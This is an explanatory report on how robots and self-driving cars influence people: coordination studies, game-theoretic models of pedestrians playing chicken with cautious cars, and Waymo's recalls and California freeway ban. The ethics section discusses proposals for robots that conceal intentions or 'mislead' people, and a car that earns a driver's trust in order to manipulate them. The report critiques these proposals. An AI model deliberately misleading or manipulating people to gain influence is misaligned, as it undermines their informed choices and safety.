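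Sagheb and colleagues tested whether unpredictability preserves a robot's influence, using a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people carrying blocks across a room. The unpredictable version sometimes backed away early and sometimes only when the person was close. Over 25 crossings, it spent much less time backing away than an ordinary leader-follower version (p < 0.001). This shows that people gave way to it more, but it is weaker evidence that unpredictability preserves influence, because the ordinary drone's influence did not fade significantly over those crossings (p = 0.09).

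The driving study *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes a person with two hidden variables. The first is the person's current strategy, such as defensive driving. The second is the rule by which that strategy changes in response to the car, and this rule can change too. The car estimates both variables and plans over future encounters. Solving this planning problem exactly is usually impractical, so the study uses an approximation.

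Twenty people each drove 60 times with each of three cars, half of the runs on a highway and half at an intersection.

| Car | Did its influence last? |
|---|---|
| Leader-follower planner | No, drivers found ways round it |
| The same planner with random noise added | No |
| Planner with a model of how drivers change | Yes, it still slowed drivers or crossed ahead of them after 30 encounters |

Drivers made less progress against the last car than against either of the others (p < 0.001), and rated it the hardest to predict. Random noise made little difference, so the car has to be unpredictable about the things that drivers would otherwise exploit. The last car also had fewer collisions at the intersection, which is some evidence that a less predictable car need not be more dangerous. However, most participants were young men who had played racing games, and the only penalty for a crash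 was lost points.

### If the car always stops

The people who outwaited the robot in the hallway had worked out that it would give way. Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, applied the same reasoning to crosswalks. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) includes a scene set in 2050 in which self-driving cars are stuck in gridlock in Manhattan and San Francisco. According to UC Santa Cruz, the model treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but neither wants a collision. Because self-driving cars avoid risk by design, pedestrians can step out "with impunity", which puts the cars at a strategic disadvantage and slows them down in city traffic.

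The argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose a pedestrian who waits loses T seconds, and being hit is as bad for them as losing C seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out costs the pedestrian pC on average. Waiting is better only if

p > T / C

For a wait of 2 seconds, this gives:

| Cost of contact to the pedestrian, C | Waiting is better if the car fails to stop more often than |
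|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 67% |
| 100 seconds | 2% |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 0.0002% |

A very small risk is enough to deter somebody who is afraid of being hit. But a pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop sees no risk, and so has no reason to wait, however bad a collision would be. If each stop delays the car by 10 seconds, a trip with 30 such encounters takes 5 minutes longer.

This is the extreme case, because real pedestrians also wait out of politeness, habit or respect for the law. A fine for stepping out would enter a pedestrian's calculation in the same way as being hit, so the deterrent doesn't have to be injury.

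Manufacturers have strong reasons to keep p as close to zero as possible. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. A manufacturer that made its cars more assertive would then be responsible for the resulting crashes.

Pedestrians can exploit a cautious car only if they can recognise one, as Millard-Ball acknowledges in The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 10% of the time, self-driving cars always stop, and the two look alike. With T at 2 seconds and C at 100, pedestrians will wait as long as the average car fails to stop more than 2% of the time, which holds until self-driving cars make up 80% of traffic. If self-driving cars carry a conspicuous roof sensor, pedestrians can start exploiting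 the first one that arrives.

### Chicken, one step at a time

In practice, neither side decides all at once. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the approach to a crossing point as a series of small games, called Sequential Chicken. The players are a car and a pedestrian, or two vehicles, meeting where no sign gives either one priority. Each moves toward the crossing point along a row of squares. On every turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They collide if both are in the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0, at once.

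With the car y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away, the value of the game is the value of the Nash equilibrium of this table:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Each entry is the value of the game that follows, so solving the game means working backwards from the collision. All values are in seconds, which avoids putting time and injury on some other common scale.

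The last chance to avoid a collision comes when both are three squares away. If both go fast, they meet in square 1. If both go slow, they reach square 2 together, and from there every combination of moves ends in a collision. One has to slow down while the other goes fast, but nothing determines which. If slowing for one turn loses half a second and the penalty for a collision is 100, each slows with a probability just under one half at the equilibrium, and they collide about half the time.

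That prospect is bad enough to make both sides want to settle who goes first earlier. The order is clear once one slows and the other doesn't. At the equilibrium, the chance that someone has yielded rises as they approach but never reaches 100%.

Suppose the car always goes slow when there is a conflict. At three squares the pedestrian can go fast, lose no time and avoid the collision. The same is true on every earlier turn, so the pedestrian never slows and the car always goes second. To get through first even some of the time, the car must keep some chance of not yielding, which in this game means some chance of a collision.

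Two players can "collide" without touching, because the final squares are large enough to hold both. The penalty may therefore be an invasion of personal space, and a car might deter people by coming uncomfortably close without hitting anyone. But the table above shows that if the penalty is worth only 3 seconds to the pedestrian, the car would have to press on in more than two-thirds of encounters.

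### Trying it with a real vehicle

The 2020 review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* describes how Camara and colleagues fitted the model to people playing Sequential Chicken in the laboratory. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a physical self-driving vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. Every half-second, the vehicle calculated whether it and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it chose "fast" or "slow" at random, using the probabilities from the game.

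Safety rules limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres a second, and pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile to slow them to a similar pace. The vehicle's obstacle detection could not stop it for pedestrians, so a passenger held a switch that cut the power when released. Participants were told that the vehicle might try to pass in front of them.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave in the street, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. People also became more likely to yield as they got nearer. This pattern is more informative, and the model matched it well. The model fit best when it treated a collision as only as bad as a 3-second delay.

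Nobody thinks being run over is only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding an invasion of their personal space. The vehicle also probably didn't frighten them, because it moved at a fraction of walking speed and somebody was ready to stop it. The passenger had to cut the power three times, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, who they had found would always stop the vehicle.

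The vehicle treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, so the two sides were not playing the same game, although the fitted model assumes they were. The study supports the model as a description of how people give way at close range. It doesn't show how much time a car would save by playing chicken, because it had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields.

### Do people treat machines worse than people?

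In the crossing game, people exploit a cautious machine only because of the incentives, so they would treat an equally cautious human driver the same way. People may also feel less obliged to be considerate to a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reviews experiments in which people play simple games for money or points, and reports that they cooperate significantly less with an AI agent than with a person when they know which they are dealing with. Researchers call this algorithm exploitation.

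The study found that the effect does not appear in every culture. That makes it hard to treat exploitation as a fixed feature of human psychology, and a car company can't assume that drivers in a new country will treat its cars as drivers did in the last one. The study also cites earlier work in which machines led people to cooperate over repeated encounters when the people didn't know whether their partner was human. Knowing that the partner is a machine seems to matter, which is a second reason recognisable self-driving cars may have a harder time in traffic. But the laboratory game involved no physical danger, which is the main reason people wait at the curb.

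### Coordination or manipulation?

If people learn to take advantage of a cautious machine, designers may want it to be more assertive. Sagheb and colleagues argue that a car will inevitably have some influence on how people drive around it, so its designers should plan for that effect. A car that always yields encourages other drivers to be aggressive, and one that cuts in makes them defensive.

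The work on mutual adaptation supports this argument, because the robot behaved in a way that few people would object to in a colleague. It used information about its sensor that the person lacked when it turned the table towards the door, and it gave way to people who insisted.

Critics can start with Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence. A robot's policy is influential if it increases the robot's expected reward and changes what the person does. The definition leaves out the person's reward, so it covers both a merge that helps everybody and a car that holds a driver back for no good reason. In the driving studies, participants earned points for progress, and the car earned its reward by preventing that progress.

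The stronger objection is to robots concealing their intentions. Sagheb and colleagues note that engineers typically design robots to reveal their intentions, and propose "the opposite", with robots that may "mislead" people. Hiding whether a car gives any weight to avoiding a collision works only while the driver remains uncertain. A car that edges over the line also changes what a driver does, but it shows the driver what it is about to do, and it works better the more clearly the driver understands this.

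A machine can be unpredictable without deceiving anyone. If a car refuses to back off a fifth of the time, its maker could publish that figure, and drivers in the merge game would still do better to yield. The random choices in Sequential Chicken also work when both sides know the probabilities. Soni and Fox told their participants what the vehicle would do because they thought a true understanding of it was useful to the pedestrians.

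How open a system is with people also doesn't determine whether they benefit. Xie and colleagues imagine a car that earns a speeding driver's trust over several days so that it can slow them down before a construction zone. The driver might be safer, but would probably overtake if they knew the plan. In the bottle experiment, the researchers told participants that the robot had "a mind of its own", which was fairly open. But the "better" bottle was whichever one the person had not chosen, so those who switched gained nothing outside the experiment's scoring.

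Consent is harder to get on the road than in either of these experiments, because a driver has no say over the car in the next lane, whereas someone who dislikes a robot arm can stop using it. Sun and colleagues' courtesy penalty would limit how much that car inconveniences the driver, but it counts only inconvenience during the current encounter. It would not penalize the car for misleading the driver or for changing how they drive the next day.

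## What have driverless cars on public roads shown about coordinating with people?

Driverless taxis now deal every day with people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Alphabet's Waymo runs the leading service in the United States. Its latest recalls, in November 2026, covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) counts 15 American cities with Waymo cars, while the company's own figure is 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Five of those areas had freeway service until Waymo suspended it in November. Amazon's Zoox has launched a service in Las Vegas (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*).

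Waymo reports in *From the road* (2026) that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles with no human driver by the end of March 2026. Those miles involved far more contact with people than any simulator study provides, but most of the published results are about crashes.

### What is public about the cars' human model

Waymo has released the research code for its Reference Driver model under a non-commercial license and suggests that the approach could be extended to interactions between road users. However, the model is a benchmark for testing, and its code does not show how the cars on the road predict what people around them will do.

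American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

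Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After Waymo changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before the change.

The error required a model in which the bus driver was trying to go somewhere and the car was in the way. A planner that treated the bus only as a moving obstacle would have had no reason to do this. A stopped bus can be letting children off or waiting for a blocked road to clear. The software seems to have acted as if the bus was waiting, although the flashing lights indicated that children were getting off.

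To remedy the fault, Waymo updated its cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way, which protects children even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault, while the Austin school district reported 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the violations the agency knew of came after Waymo had installed it.

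The recall filing does not identify the prediction method or what changed in it, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the cars solve a game, use a neural network's forecast or combine the two. It also doesn't state how confident the software must be that the car is blocking somebody before the car moves.

### The crash record in ordinary traffic

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below cover miles driven up to March 2026. The other rows come from the company's September update, Waymo (2026). By then, the total had reached 270 million miles.

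| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

Chance could greatly affect the first figure because Waymo's cars had so few crashes. Waymo estimates that they had 47 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes for Waymo and about 50 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement.

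The choice of benchmark is a more serious limit. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

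A peer-reviewed study of 56 million Waymo miles found 96% fewer intersection crashes than among human drivers, eWeek reports. This is the most relevant figure for coordination because drivers at intersections have to settle who goes first. Cars that regularly misjudged what other people were about to do would probably not achieve it. But a car can also prevent many of these crashes by never running a red light and by waiting whenever it is in doubt, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from predicting people well.

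Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This strengthens the comparison, because a car that braked unexpectedly would be hit from behind more often, and the resulting injuries would count against it. Injury counts do not capture minor collisions like those in two federal crash reports from San Francisco in November 2025, which both involve a stationary Waymo car and no reported injuries.

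Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13189*, a copy of a crash report, describes a Waymo car that had stopped at a stop sign when an SUV ran into it from behind. The SUV's driver may have been distracted, or may have expected the car to move off sooner. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13066*, the car was queuing to turn right. When the traffic ahead moved on, the car stayed put to yield to a bus in the next lane, and was then in a collision involving a bus. Neither crash would appear in the injury figures. Two reports can't show how often other people hit Waymo's cars, but they do show that legal liability and good coordination are separate questions, since a car that isn't to blame for a rear-end collision may still have stopped when nobody expected it to.

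Driverless cars have had problems in ordinary traffic too. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating the crash.

### When the traffic lights went out

In ordinary traffic, signals and road markings often determine who goes first. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic signals. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, Autonomous Vehicle International reports, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

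When traffic lights are dead, drivers expect each other to stop and take turns, as at a four-way stop. Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. But Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often recognise a dead light and apply the right rule. The weak point was a safeguard that lets an unsure car ask a person at the company to confirm that its choice is safe. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet law center, Waymo said the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog that delayed some replies.

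A small shortfall in staff can cause long waits. Suppose, for illustration, that a team can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait six minutes for an answer. Cars in a fleet that runs the same software can hesitate all over the city at the same time, whereas a person who hesitates at a dark junction holds up one queue, and the next driver may be bolder.

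The public explanation accounts for the delays but not for why the cars were uncertain. A car might have requested help because it couldn't determine whether a traffic light was out, which would be a perception problem, or because it couldn't predict whether the other drivers would take turns. Waymo has not made clear how many requests had each cause.

Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. According to the commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. Human drivers can wave at each other or reverse to let somebody out.

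Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. By early January it was updating the fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The update should better prepare the cars for dark signals in the next power cut, but it does not by itself help them work out what an officer or another driver wants.

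### Cones across a freeway lane

Road workers who close a lane with cones and signs rely on drivers to stay out of it. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed this way. The company described the first incidents of 2026 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a later filing that covers the autumn.

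| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered planned work zones in Phoenix, six times | Did not recognise the closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the work zone, or both |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Did not properly recognise and avoid closed lanes |
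| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes marked with cones | As above |

The Phoenix incidents look like failures of perception, or at least of interpreting what the sensors detected. The cars in the Bay Area may instead have noticed the cones and recognised that the lane was closed, but wrongly given more weight to some other hazard. It is unclear from Waymo's wording how many of the seven cars did that.

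Cones across a freeway lane mean that somebody may be standing where no one normally stands. The cars failed to account for this, though these filings do not list a bad forecast of how a person would move as a cause. A rider quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) described the car driving through cones, swerving around large trucks and speeding away from the police.

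The June update made the cars better at recognising work zones, prioritised work zones over other freeway hazards and had the cars slow down if they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles in work zones and let remote staff do more to help. Waymo resumed some freeway service on June 25, and Bay Area service was due back around the end of July. By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. The three entries on November 9 came after another software change, on November 6, that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

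Failures continued after repeated fixes, which suggests that the updates handled particular patterns of signs and cones better than closed roads in general. The public filings don't contain enough detail to confirm this. Alternatively, the later incidents may have had a separate cause, because the autumn recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while the earlier recall covered only the fifth.

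### A gap between the patrol cars

In a traffic break, highway patrol officers slow or stop all the traffic behind them so that someone can clear the road ahead. The drivers at the front have no sign to obey and often have empty road ahead of them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because an officer who swerves across the lanes with lights flashing probably doesn't want to be overtaken. A driver who has never heard of traffic breaks can infer this by asking why the officer is driving so strangely.

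On November 6, 2026, officers were holding traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area while debris was cleared. A Waymo car reached the stopped line and tried to get around it. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused, and an officer swerved into the gap. The car then returned to the queue. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* bases this account on a passenger's video and the highway patrol's statement. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

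The cause is not public. The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, a failure of perception. It may have recognised them but had no rule for a traffic break. Or it may have had a general rule about yielding to police but misread these officers' intentions, and treated their cars as slow or broken-down vehicles that it could pass. The hesitation at the gap fits all three explanations.

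The officers improvised and had no contact with Waymo before or during the encounter. They could block the car because it would not drive into a patrol car. That caution, which pedestrians could exploit for their own convenience, let the police correct a mistake. But it took several officers to contain one robotaxi while they were also trying to protect someone clearing the road.

### California's freeway ban

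The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The ban covers the company's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department based this judgment on the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones where people and equipment were present.

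The department listed the traffic break among the recent incidents, but gave the construction zones as its reason for the ban. It imposed the ban even though Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction incidents on Highway 101. Waymo's cars may still use ordinary streets in California. The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problems.

Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too. Its freeway rides in California had now been halted twice that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 19, the company filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways as a temporary one.

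### An officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

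Drivers at such a junction expect an officer's instruction to apply until the officer changes it. If a truck passes between a driver and an officer who has just signaled "stop", the driver assumes that the officer is still there and still wants the traffic to wait. The collision probably happened because the car treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. The published accounts don't confirm this sequence or identify what the car hit.

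If that is right, a perception gap triggered the failure, but the error was in the software's model of the officer. The software needs to remember what the officer asked for and assume it still applies. Better cameras would not have solved the problem, because no sensor can see through a truck. Waymo finished updating its fleet to address the problem on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Hogan raises a harder case, in which the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer.

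### Does avoiding crashes measure coordination?

British law uses a standard similar to the "careful, competent" driver that Waymo's Reference Driver represents. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons.

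The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same behavior. Before Waymo decided to issue the school bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. If people do it often, a car that does it occasionally could compare well with the average driver but would still fall short of a careful and competent one, who waits until the stop arm is retracted.

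Either standard can miss bad coordination if it is based only on crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, and the car at the traffic break ended up back in the queue. Of the failures that led to these recalls and the ban, only the one at the hand-directed junction is known to have caused a collision. The rest led to no known collisions, partly because officers, road workers and other drivers made up for the cars' mistakes.

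Crash rates also leave out delay. If a robotaxi stands at a dark junction for five minutes with 20 vehicles stuck behind it, the other drivers lose 100 minutes in total, but the crash rate stays the same. The reactive robot in the Caltech cafeteria was also perfectly safe, but it stood still whenever the room was crowded. Fleet operators could publish the delay their cars impose on others and how often a person has to step in to move or block a car. Those figures would be better evidence of coordination than crash rates are, although a low number of interventions could also mean that nobody was there to intervene.

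A better benchmark driver might catch some of these failures before they happen on the road. Waymo says the Reference Driver can already model how a competent person avoids getting into a conflict. To judge the car on Interstate 280, however, the Reference Driver would also need to represent what the officers wanted from the traffic behind them. So far its designers have supplied the traffic norms by hand, but during a traffic break the officers set the norm themselves at the time.
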